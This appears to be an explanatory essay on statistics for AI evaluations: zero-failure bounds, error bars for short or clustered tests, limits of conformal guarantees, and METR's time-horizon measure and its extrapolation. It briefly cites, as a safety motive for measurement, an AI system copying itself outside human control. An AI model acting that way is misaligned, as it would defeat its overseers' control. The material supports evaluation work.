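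The correction also requires counting every test, which people who browse a record for odd patterns rarely do. They can instead search one half of the record, pick the subset where the rule does worst, and test only that subset on the other half at the 5% level. This works for any search, however informal, but each step uses only half the data, so a real limit can go unnoticed in the first half or fail to reach significance in the second.

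A user may also want the best estimate for every subset instead of a verdict on one. Small subsets produce the most extreme figures, high and low, simply because chance affects them most. The remedy is to pull each figure toward the overall accuracy, and to pull harder when the subset is small:

adjusted accuracy = (correct cases + k × overall accuracy) / (n + k)

Adjusting a subset's accuracy with the constant k is like adding k cases to the subset at the overall accuracy. If A is the overall accuracy and τ is the standard deviation of the subsets' true accuracies, a suitable value is k = A(1 − A)/τ² − 1. With an overall accuracy of 85% and a τ of 5 points, k is 50. A subset with 6 correct out of 10 and one with 120 out of 200 both have a raw accuracy of 60%, but their adjusted accuracies are 81% and 65%.

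Like shrunken regression weights, these estimates are closer to the truth on average, but they can hide a small subset where the rule fails. Anyone who is worried about such failures should report the raw counts too.

### The rule of three

Sometimes a test produces no failures at all. This does not show that the failure rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

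p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so the limit is close to 3/n for large n. Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in more than 30 patients.

| Trials without a failure | Rule of three | Exact limit | Error of the rule |
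|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | +16% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | +5.2% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | +1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.299% | +0.3% |

Like the rule of 72, the rule of three has a domain of validity. With a tolerance of 5%, it holds from 32 trials upwards. With fewer trials the error is larger but still cautious, because 3/n is always higher than the exact limit. For a 99% limit, the 3 becomes 4.6.

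If the true failure rate were above this limit, a clean run this long would happen less than 5% of the time. The limit is not an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower. At the same 5% threshold, showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 clean trials.

Splitting the data into subgroups weakens the limit, just as it weakens a comparison. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups such as age bands. If none of the 300 patients in a trial has a serious reaction, the upper limit on the reaction rate is 1% overall, but if only 30 of them were over 80, the limit for that group is about 10%. If a researcher divides the 300 into ten groups of 30 and wants 95% confidence that all ten limits hold, each limit rises from about 10% to 16%.

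The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked when they report no adverse effects. If testers catch only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

Independence is the assumption that tests of AI systems violate most easily. Suppose an evaluator writes ten harmful requests, words each in ten ways, and finds that a model refuses all 100. The rule of three gives a limit of 3%. But if a model that refuses one wording of a request always refuses the others, she has run only ten independent trials, and the limit is 25.9%. The correct limit probably lies between these figures, but she cannot work out where from her results. To estimate how strongly the outcomes for different wordings are correlated, she would need some variation in the outcomes, and the model refused every time.

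### The usual error bar for AI test scores

Most tests do produce some failures, and evaluators can then put an error bar around the score. If a model answers a share p̂ of n questions correctly, the usual 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This method of calculating error bars relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent draws follows a nearly normal distribution. Miller (2024) argues for the method in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions, so the error bar describes how far the score might move with a different sample. He says developers tend to highlight the highest score without checking whether the lead could be due to chance.

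The error bar is itself a rule of thumb. It is calculated from a score and a number of questions, and 95% of such intervals are supposed to contain the model's true accuracy. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one generated 200 sets of results for tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then counted how often the interval contained the true accuracy, which is called its coverage.

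At 100 questions, they report a coverage of 92.5%. Their set-up is simple enough to work out the coverage of the shorter tests exactly.

| Questions | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 30 | 87.5% |
| 100 | 92.5% |

The worst errors occur when scores are near 0% or 100%. A model that answers all 20 questions on a test correctly gets an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. For 18 correct answers, the interval runs from 77% to an impossible 103%. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times and measures how much the score varies, also gives an interval from 100% to 100% for a perfect score, because every resample is perfect too.

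Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for a single score. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy θ for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error comes from θ itself instead of from the score:

|p̂ − θ| ≤ 1.96 √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

The 95% Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100% for 20 correct answers out of 20, and from 70% to 97% for 18. Another option is a Bayesian interval that treats all accuracies as equally likely before seeing the results. For 20 out of 20, it is almost identical to the Wilson interval. The "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but tends to be wider than necessary.

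The simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian interval, because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues drew them from narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals for short tests were too wide, though the excess shrank fairly quickly as they added questions. In safety work, an interval that is too wide usually does less harm than one that is too narrow.

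They decline to name a sample size at which the usual method becomes safe, and the arithmetic supports that decision. If a model's true accuracy is 99%, there is a 37% chance that it answers 100 questions without an error and gets an error bar of zero width. The chance is the same for 1,000 questions at 99.9% accuracy. The method's reliability depends on the expected number of the rarer outcome, so it can be unreliable for a test of rare failures even with a thousand questions.

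Miller claims the method is valid for large numbers of questions, and his critics accept that it works for tests with thousands. They disagree about how often tests have enough questions. Expert-written tests can be short. Bowyer and colleagues mention a mathematics competition with 15 problems and a set of 75 machine-learning tasks. Evaluators also end up with short tests when they split long ones by topic.

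Miller offers ways to get more out of a given number of questions. One is to have the model answer each question several times. In his example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, even unlimited repeats would remove only two-thirds of the score's variance, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. In that case, ten attempts at each of 100 questions are about as informative as one attempt at each of 250.

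He also suggests comparing two models question by question when both take the same test. The same questions tend to be hard for both, so much of the variation cancels out. If their question scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them this way halves the variance of the difference. Miller puts the reduction at a third, but his own figures imply a half. Detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power then takes about 727 questions, not the 969 he calculates.

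### Questions that share a source

Many tests include several questions about one passage or the same question in several languages. For these tests, Miller proposes a clustered standard error, which adds the covariances between questions in the same group to the usual formula. The error bar widens if answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together, and stays about the same if they are uncorrelated.

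He compared the two formulas on real results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the usual one, which makes the test about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. On a mathematics test with 250 problems, each given in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. On a third test, which has only three or four questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10.

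*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical standard errors for language-model tests are 40% to 60% too small. If so, nominal 95% confidence intervals contain the true value only 57% to 76% of the time.

Clustered errors also have limits, because they estimate the variation between sources from the sources in the test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows what happens when there are few sources. The study used GSM-Symbolic, a test of school mathematics problems built from templates whose names and numbers can change. A small language model attempted each problem many times. Qiu then repeatedly drew 100 problems, varying the number of templates they came from.

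| 100 problems drawn as | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the usual 95% interval | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates × 1 variant | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The usual interval stayed about 13.5 points wide regardless of the number of templates, although the score varied more than three times as much with ten templates as with a hundred. Resampling whole templates helped, but with ten templates the interval still missed the target too often. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, intervals made by resampling whole projects covered the target 53% of the time for 40 tasks from two projects and 0% for 40 tasks from one, because resampling needs more than one project.

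The missing information has to come from outside the test. Survey statisticians describe the effect of clustering with the formula

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions per source and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from 15 other school problems. For ten variants per template this gives 7.66, so the error bar should be √7.66, or about 2.8, times as wide. With this correction, coverage on the clustered samples rose to between 93% and 98%.

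The same factor reduces the information in 100 problems from ten templates to about that of 13 independent problems. If a model made no errors on them, the upper limit on its failure rate would be roughly 20%, not 3%. Telling 90% from 80% would take about 1,520 cases per group instead of 199.

These figures depend heavily on ρ. For a typical system on SWE-bench Verified, ρ was only about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Qiu warns that ρ is specific to each pairing of model and test, so an estimate from one model may not suit another. The correction also failed for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, with coverage reaching only 76% with ten templates. An evaluator checking whether a model ever produces a dangerous answer in many attempts would use a similar statistic.

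Shared sources can also undermine the separation between data used for searching and data used for confirming. Qiu first split his templates at random within each difficulty level, and later noticed that easy and hard templates often came from the same original problem. His first set contained about 35 original problems, and between 28 and 37 (depending on the split) also appeared in the held-out set. Splitting by original problem instead left the single-attempt results unchanged but lowered coverage for the 16-attempt score from 80% to 76%. That drop may partly reflect having fewer distinct problems to learn from.

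### What no finite sample can guarantee

More data and better error bars still describe averages over groups, but a user often wants a guarantee for a single case. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) studied how close she can get to that guarantee without assuming anything about how inputs relate to outcomes. They consider methods that put an interval around each prediction, with a guarantee that it will contain the outcome at least 95% of the time.

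Keeping that promise on average is easy with a method called split conformal prediction. The user builds a rule on part of her record and measures the size of its errors on the remaining n cases. She sorts those errors from smallest to largest and picks the one with rank 0.95(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 held-out cases, this is the 95th smallest error. She then forms an interval around each new prediction by adding and subtracting that error. If the new case comes from the same population, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the interval contains the outcome at least 95% of the time, even if the rule is poor.

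Barber and colleagues illustrate how an average can hide complete failure with a doctor whose intervals are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman showed that no method can guarantee 95% accuracy at every value of a continuous feature unless its intervals are infinitely long on average. This is because a finite record almost never includes a case at exactly a given value, and the outcomes there could be anything unless we assume that similar cases have similar outcomes.

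Barber and colleagues therefore asked for less: 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to use intervals that cover 99.5% of all cases. Even if the remaining 0.5% all fell within one group of the minimum size, the intervals would miss only 5% of that group. But such intervals are usually very wide, and the paper proves that no method can do much better. The requirement is hard to meet because it applies to every group that large, including ones nobody would think to name, such as an arbitrary collection of cases where the rule happens to fail.

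The result changes if the user names a limited set of groups beforehand. She can then repeat the conformal calculation within each group and, for a case in several groups, use the widest of their intervals. Each group needs at least 19 held-out cases for a 95% interval to have a finite width, and many more for the width to be stable. Barber and colleagues show that this gives useful intervals as long as the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. An evaluator can therefore support a claim about requests in French or tasks that take people over an hour, but not about every kind of request that someone might later define.

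All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same population as the tested ones, so even a very large sample gives no guarantee about a kind of case the test left out. Suppose a system passes 300 independent trials without a failure, but 5% of its later use is of a kind the trials did not include. The upper limit on the failure rate is 1% for the kinds of use in the trials, but the rate for the other 5% of use could be as high as 100%. The overall failure rate could therefore be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%.

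Lowering that figure requires either trials of the missing kind or an assumption that connects it to the tested cases. The rule of 72 extends safely to untried interest rates because an exact formula connects them to the tested ones. For most rules, the user has to assume that a trend continues or that similar cases behave alike. She can partly check this assumption by setting aside the most extreme cases in her record, building the rule on the rest, and measuring its error on the cases she set aside. If a rule built on tasks of up to one hour predicts results on two-hour tasks well, that is some evidence for extending it from two hours to four, but very little for extending it to a week.

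## Are tasks that take people longer harder for AI?

Evaluators often assume that tasks get steadily harder for AI the longer they take people, and use this assumption to extend results from short tasks to longer ones. METR, a research non-profit, built its best-known measure on an exact version of this rule of thumb. The rule holds well across METR's software tasks as a whole, but much less well within one range of task lengths and in some other kinds of work.

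### From success rates to a time horizon

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is 0 for a 50% chance and 1.39 for an 80% chance. METR's rule is that the log-odds fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human working time rises. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, use a formula equivalent to

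log(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

where p is the chance that an AI system completes a task and t is the time the task takes a skilled person. The numbers h and β come from the system's results. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. The slope β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR puts its average at about 0.6 on these tasks, which means that doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or 1.8.

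| Human working time | Predicted success of a system with a one-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 91% |
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 8% |

The same line gives horizons for other success rates. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon lies 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon, so it is about a fifth as long. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons.

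METR used 170 tasks, of which 66 were single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is likely to contain a password. Another 97 were software tasks lasting from a minute to 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research tasks rated at eight hours each. METR timed professionals with about five years of relevant experience and took the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the time instead. Each AI system attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. METR used logistic regression to find the h and β that best fitted the results, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

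Safety evaluators want a measure like this because the actions they worry about most are long projects. Kwa and colleagues mention developing weapons of mass destruction and an AI system copying itself outside human control. Many developers have also promised to match their safeguards to measured capabilities. Unlike a score of 60% on a programming test, a horizon in hours can be compared with the time experts would need for such a project, to estimate how close a system is to completing it. The comparison assumes that the line continues beyond the tested lengths and applies to the dangerous work.

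In a note that METR published in January 2026, Thomas Kwa explains that a horizon does not measure how long an AI system can work alone, since systems usually finish tasks much faster than people. A four-hour horizon also doesn't mean that people can hand over every task shorter than four hours, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

The estimates are also imprecise. METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons at other success rates depend on the assumed straight line. If a system improves only on very long tasks, its fitted line becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall even if it has not become worse at any task. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, which agrees with the rule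 of three. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no system could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

### Whose working time counts

How long a task takes people depends on who does it. METR compared its contractors with its own staff on a few real problems in its software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, because the staff already knew the code. AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the staff's times would predict.

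One of these problems, adding comments to ten files, took a staff member five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. The OpenAI model o1 had a horizon of about 39 minutes. With an average slope, the formula predicts that o1 would succeed 86% of the time on a five-minute task and 32% of the time on a 93-minute one. o1 failed all eight attempts. The sample is tiny, but it suggests the rule works better when it uses the time taken by a skilled person who is new to the project.

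Timing only successful attempts also selects cases by outcome. On long tasks, often fewer than half of METR's professionals succeeded, and the average leaves out those who ran out of time or gave up. Kwa and colleagues therefore expect the listed times for long tasks to be too short. When they applied the horizon method to the professionals, they got a horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid the professionals for up to eight hours per task. They attribute the short horizon to a payment scheme that rewarded people for abandoning hard tasks early.

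### Replacing the straight line with a curve

The formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from 2 minutes to 4 or from 2 hours to 4. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's later set of 228 tasks, with results from 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with

log(p / (1 − p)) = αⱼ − β × f(log₂ t)

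where αⱼ is the ability of system j. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can bend, but difficulty never falls as time increases. All 26 systems share the same f and the same β.

METR had already tried fitting a separate curve to each system, but these curves did not predict better than straight lines, probably because they have higher variance. A shared curve reduces that variance by using every system's results. Nguyen and Fithian also built a second version, in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

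They tested both versions on held-out data by dividing the 79 task families into five groups, fitting each version to four groups and scoring its predictions on the fifth, until every group had been tested. Keeping each family in a single group kept tasks closely related to a test task out of the data used for fitting.

The four scores were the Brier score, a logarithmic score, and one measure each for the 50% and 80% horizons. The 50% measure penalizes failures on tasks shorter than the estimated horizon and successes on longer tasks equally, while the 80% measure penalizes those failures four times as much as those successes. Using three ways of weighting the tasks gave 12 comparisons. Both versions did better than a straight line with a shared slope in all 12, and that line had beaten METR's original formula in 11. The comparisons overlap, so 12 wins are much weaker evidence than they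 would be in independent tests. For most individual systems, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The fitted curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is only slightly harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Outside that range, the curve is close to the straight line.

Because of the flat stretch, equal increases in horizon on METR's logarithmic chart can reflect unequal improvements in ability. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. In an invented example, the log-odds of success fall by 0.4 over the shorter range and by 2.0 over the longer one. A system with a 3-minute horizon then already completes 40% of 30-minute tasks, so a small improvement is enough to raise its horizon to 30 minutes. A system with a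 30-minute horizon completes only 12% of 5-hour tasks, so it needs a much larger improvement to reach a 5-hour horizon. Nguyen and Fithian reach the same conclusion from the data.

METR's published horizons may still be good measures of general ability. After rescaling, they match the ability scores αⱼ from the second version almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Evaluators can therefore use them to rank systems, even where they are inaccurate estimates of the length of task that a system completes half the time.

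Nobody has established why the curve flattens. Recordings show that METR's professionals spent 25% to 75% of their time on 5- to 15-minute tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If that time varies between tasks, some tasks may take people longer only because they have longer instructions, which hardly slow an AI system. The switch between task sets may also contribute. Tasks under a minute came from a separate set that METR timed differently, and Kwa and colleagues noticed a sudden change in success rates between the two sets.

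Over the full range, the relation between human time and difficulty is still strong. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of tasks only from which AI systems solved them. On METR's 170 tasks, that difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, which accounted for 81% of the variation (R² = 0.81). But the longest tasks take over 100,000 times as long as the shortest, and a relation can hold across such a wide range yet fail within a narrow part of it. Similarly, age predicts height very well from birth to 18, but hardly at all between 16 and 18.

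The longest available tasks take people about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could become unusually flat or steep beyond that, and that checks that assume a straight line would not detect the change.

### Repeated attempts and messy tasks

Much of a task's difficulty also depends on things other than its length. Nguyen and Fithian measured how often a system's attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed. This would happen about 60% of the time if the attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on the system and the task's length, but it happened 83% of the time. A system with a one-hour horizon may therefore complete some one-hour tasks nearly every time and others almost never, rather than having an even chance at each.

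Different AI systems tend to struggle with the same tasks, even after allowing for task length. Kwa and colleagues compared each system's success on a task with the success rate expected from the task's length. The differences had an average correlation of 0.38 across pairs of systems, so features other than length must also affect how hard a task is for AI.

One such feature may be what Kwa and colleagues call messiness. They listed 16 properties that are common in real work but rare in tests, such as an environment that changes on its own, irreversible mistakes and unstated success criteria, and counted how many applied to each of the longer tasks. Each additional property was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length.

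The average task had 3.2 of the 16 properties, and none had more than 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15, so the tests provide little evidence about work of that kind. They also chose properties that they expected to trouble current AI systems, which may exaggerate the effect and make it less useful for later systems. Success rates rose by similar amounts on messier and tidier tasks between 2023 and 2025.

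In one small METR experiment, a change that slowed people down did not lower the success rate of the AI system o1. The task was to find a fact in a collection of documents. METR replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names and removed the name of the relevant report from the question. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24. With an average slope, the rule predicts that o1's success rate would fall from 34% to about 21%, but it rose to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the report under the name in the question, which did not quite match the file, and then guessed. Without that name, it searched more widely. This was a single task with about a hundred attempts, but it shows that people and AI systems can find different things difficult.

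### Other kinds of tests

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the formula to nine existing tests, including mathematics contests, science questions, computer use and programming. METR treated a horizon as meaningless if more than half of the systems on a test had a slope below 0.25. At that slope, doubling the length of a task raises the odds of failure by only 28%.

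Some of the nine tests could not check the rule because only a system's overall score was available. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 to calculate the horizon, so the result shows what the horizon would be if the rule held. Among tests with more detailed results, the relation was strong for LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems.

The link between task length and difficulty was weak for questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. METR then ran a smaller model on 3,000 questions from a test that records how much of each video is relevant to the answer. Doubling the relevant length lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval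 from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3.

These results do not directly contradict the rule, because the rule is based on working time and a person can skip through a long video quickly. They do show that a convenient substitute for working time, such as video length, can mislead. On a test built from freelance programming jobs, o1's success also had no significant relation to the price of the job. Kwa had expected price to reflect the hours an engineer needs, and wrote in January 2026 that he still did not know why it failed to predict success.

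METR suspects video length matters little because a longer video does not add steps to answering the question. The number of steps could explain why longer tasks are harder elsewhere. If a system has a 99% chance of completing each step and one error ruins the task, it succeeds on 90% of tasks with ten steps but only 37% of tasks with 100.

The relation can also depend on how capable the system is. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, longer questions appeared harder for GPT-4 Turbo but barely harder for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even where the rule holds, horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software and reasoning tasks.

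### Thousands of workplace tasks

The largest test outside software gave much flatter slopes. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) selected more than 6,000 tasks that involve at least some text from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations, and used an AI model to write realistic examples of about 150 words. Forty-one language models wrote answers of up to 700 words. People with experience in the occupation rated each answer from 1 to 9 and estimated how long the task would take a person. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

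Across more than 60,000 ratings, the acceptance rate was 60%. The fitted line was

log-odds of acceptance = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes)

A tenfold increase in task length lowers a 60% acceptance rate by about 6.6 percentage points. METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling, or 2.0 per tenfold increase, would lower a 60% success rate by 43 points.

Task length therefore hardly helps to predict whether a worker will accept a particular answer. Compared with always predicting the average acceptance rate, it gives a skill of about 0.005 on a logarithmic measure of error, even on the data used to fit the line. The line also produces absurd horizons of about 100 hours at 50% and less than three seconds at 80%. Nearly all of the tasks in the survey take far longer than three seconds. The slope is well below METR's own cut-off of 0.83 per tenfold increase in task length. For such data, success rates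 at stated lengths are more informative than a horizon, and Mertens and colleagues also prefer them.

The slope differed between occupations. Acceptance fell significantly with task length in 11 of the 22 job families. In the rest, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which could mean that length doesn't matter there or that there is too little data to tell.

| Job family | Ratings | Slope per tenfold increase | Approximate 95% interval |
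|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 1,770 | −0.39 | −0.61 to −0.17 |
| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | −0.29 | −0.41 to −0.17 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 5,235 | −0.06 | −0.20 to +0.08 |
| Legal | 600 | +0.07 | −0.32 to +0.46 |

The legal data are consistent with both no relation and the overall slope of −0.27. The data for healthcare practitioners rule that slope out, so length seems to matter less for their tasks. None of the 22 intervals comes close to METR's slope.

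### Why the slopes differ

Mertens and colleagues fitted one line to METR's results for all systems together and got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as the slope from their own survey. They suggest that the slopes differ mainly because METR's software tasks have fairly definite solutions, while the survey covers a wide range of open-ended work. Subject matter alone cannot explain the gap, because the survey's slope for computer and mathematical jobs was only −0.29. METR's very short tasks don't explain it either, since leaving them out changed METR's slope only to −0.99.

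The format of the tasks is a more promising explanation. METR's agents have to run commands, read the results and recover from errors, so a longer task usually gives them more chances to fail. In the survey, each model received all the necessary information in a short description and wrote one answer. A job that takes a person 20 hours may involve meetings, searches and waiting that the description leaves out, so it may not take the model forty times as many steps as a half-hour job.

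The scoring method may also flatten the slope. A program checks whether METR's agents succeeded, but the survey relies on people judging answers they have not tried out at work. Mertens and colleagues expect noise in these judgements to have little effect on their estimates. They would be right if the noise were random error in a numerical outcome, but errors in a yes-or-no verdict pull success rates towards the middle. If raters gave the wrong verdict a quarter of the time, true success rates of 90% and 10% would appear as 70% and 30%.

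Errors in the reported times flatten the slope too. As an approximation,

observed slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the logarithm of the true times and E is the variance of the errors. To turn a slope of −1.08 into −0.27, errors would have to make up three-quarters of the total variance. Mertens and colleagues simulated this and found that the typical reported time would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible.

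The simulation treated the reported times as correct and added errors to them. If the reported times already contain errors, the true times vary less, and smaller errors are enough. The middle 80% of reported times run from half an hour to 25 hours. If error accounted for three-quarters of the variance in the logarithms of these times, the typical time would be wrong by a factor of roughly 2.5. Errors of that size are plausible. METR timed contractors on four programming tasks that annotators had judged to take under 15 minutes, and the contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The annotators had in mind an engineer who knew the code, so part of the difference comes from the contractors being less familiar with it.

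Errors in the times could therefore explain more of the gap than the simulation suggests. Timing workers on a sample of the survey's tasks would show how large the errors are. Having AI agents do some of the same tasks in full, opening files and checking results, would show how much of the flatness comes from asking for a single written answer.

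## Extrapolating AI progress over time and from smaller models

A time horizon describes one AI system, so forecasters need another rule of thumb to predict future systems, usually that the past trend will continue. In March 2025 METR reported that the longest horizon of any system had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues extended this trend, and their central estimate was that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, in mid-2029. They warned that most of the uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and from differences between test tasks and real work.

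### Scoring the seven-month rule

In January 2026 METR switched to a larger set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times of 196 days since 2019 (which METR still rounds to seven months), 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR did not retest its three oldest models, so the 196-day figure combines old and new measurements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes 95% intervals of 162 to 223 days for the period since 2019 and 107 to 161 days for the period since 2023. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are close to four months.

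We can score the rule as a forecast by starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and had a horizon of about 60 minutes. If the horizon doubles every T days, it will be 60 × 2^(t/T) minutes after t days.

| System | Days later | 196-day doubling | 131-day doubling | 89-day doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 164 | 1.8 hours | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
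| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 273 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 346 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 14.8 | about 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 407 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 23.8 | at least 16 |

The seven-month rule's predictions were too low by a factor of two for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 3.5 for Opus 4.6. In March 2026, METR made a correction that lowered its values for recent systems by up to 20%, far too little to close the gap.

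Whether the rule had skill depends on the reference forecast. Its mean squared error, measured in doublings, is 1.78 on the three systems with a definite value. A forecast of no change from 60 minutes has an error of 7.35, which gives the rule a skill of 0.76 relative to that forecast. But METR's original report also said that progress might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that only six data points supported this. A forecast using a four-month doubling time has an error of 0.27, which gives the seven-month rule a skill of −5.5 relative to it.

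Three systems are a small sample, and the interval around each one's horizon is wide. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every horizon in the same direction and so affects the slope less.

The 131-day and 89-day rates had an advantage in this comparison because METR estimated them from data that included GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. A fairer test is to project from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, 134 days later. The three rates then give 8.6, 10.8 and 15.1 hours, while METR measured at least 16. The fastest rate comes closest, but this is only one system, and METR could not measure its horizon well.

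### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the 2026 task set. Evaluators can measure a horizon only with tasks that the system sometimes fails, and few of METR's tasks are long enough for that. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the enlarged set nearly saturated.

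A handful of long tasks gives only a rough estimate of a system's time horizon. With METR's average slope, a system with a 16-hour horizon completes 50% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 64-hour horizon completes 77%. On ten such tasks, they would average 5.0 and 7.7 successes, and chance typically moves the count by about 1.5. The two horizons are two doublings apart, which is 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 196 days and six months at 89 days. The result for Mythos Preview is therefore evidence against the seven-month rule, but it cannot establish how much faster the true rate is.

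METR published a further update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the update second-hand, drawing on reporting by The Information. According to this account, METR added much longer tasks and found that recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take people about a working week. It also reports that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months and that no system met METR's standard on work that depends on judgement.

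GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, 556 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days give projected horizons of 7, 19 and 76 hours for that date. A horizon of one 40-hour week falls between the last two projections and implies a doubling time of about 3.4 months since February 2025. This comparison is rough because it mixes two task sets and the lengths of the new tasks are partly estimated.

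If the 40-hour figure is right, a one-month horizon is 2.1 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach it in April 2027. If progress fell back to 196 days per doubling, they would reach it in October 2027, still well before the original central estimate of mid-2029.

### One trend or a change of regime

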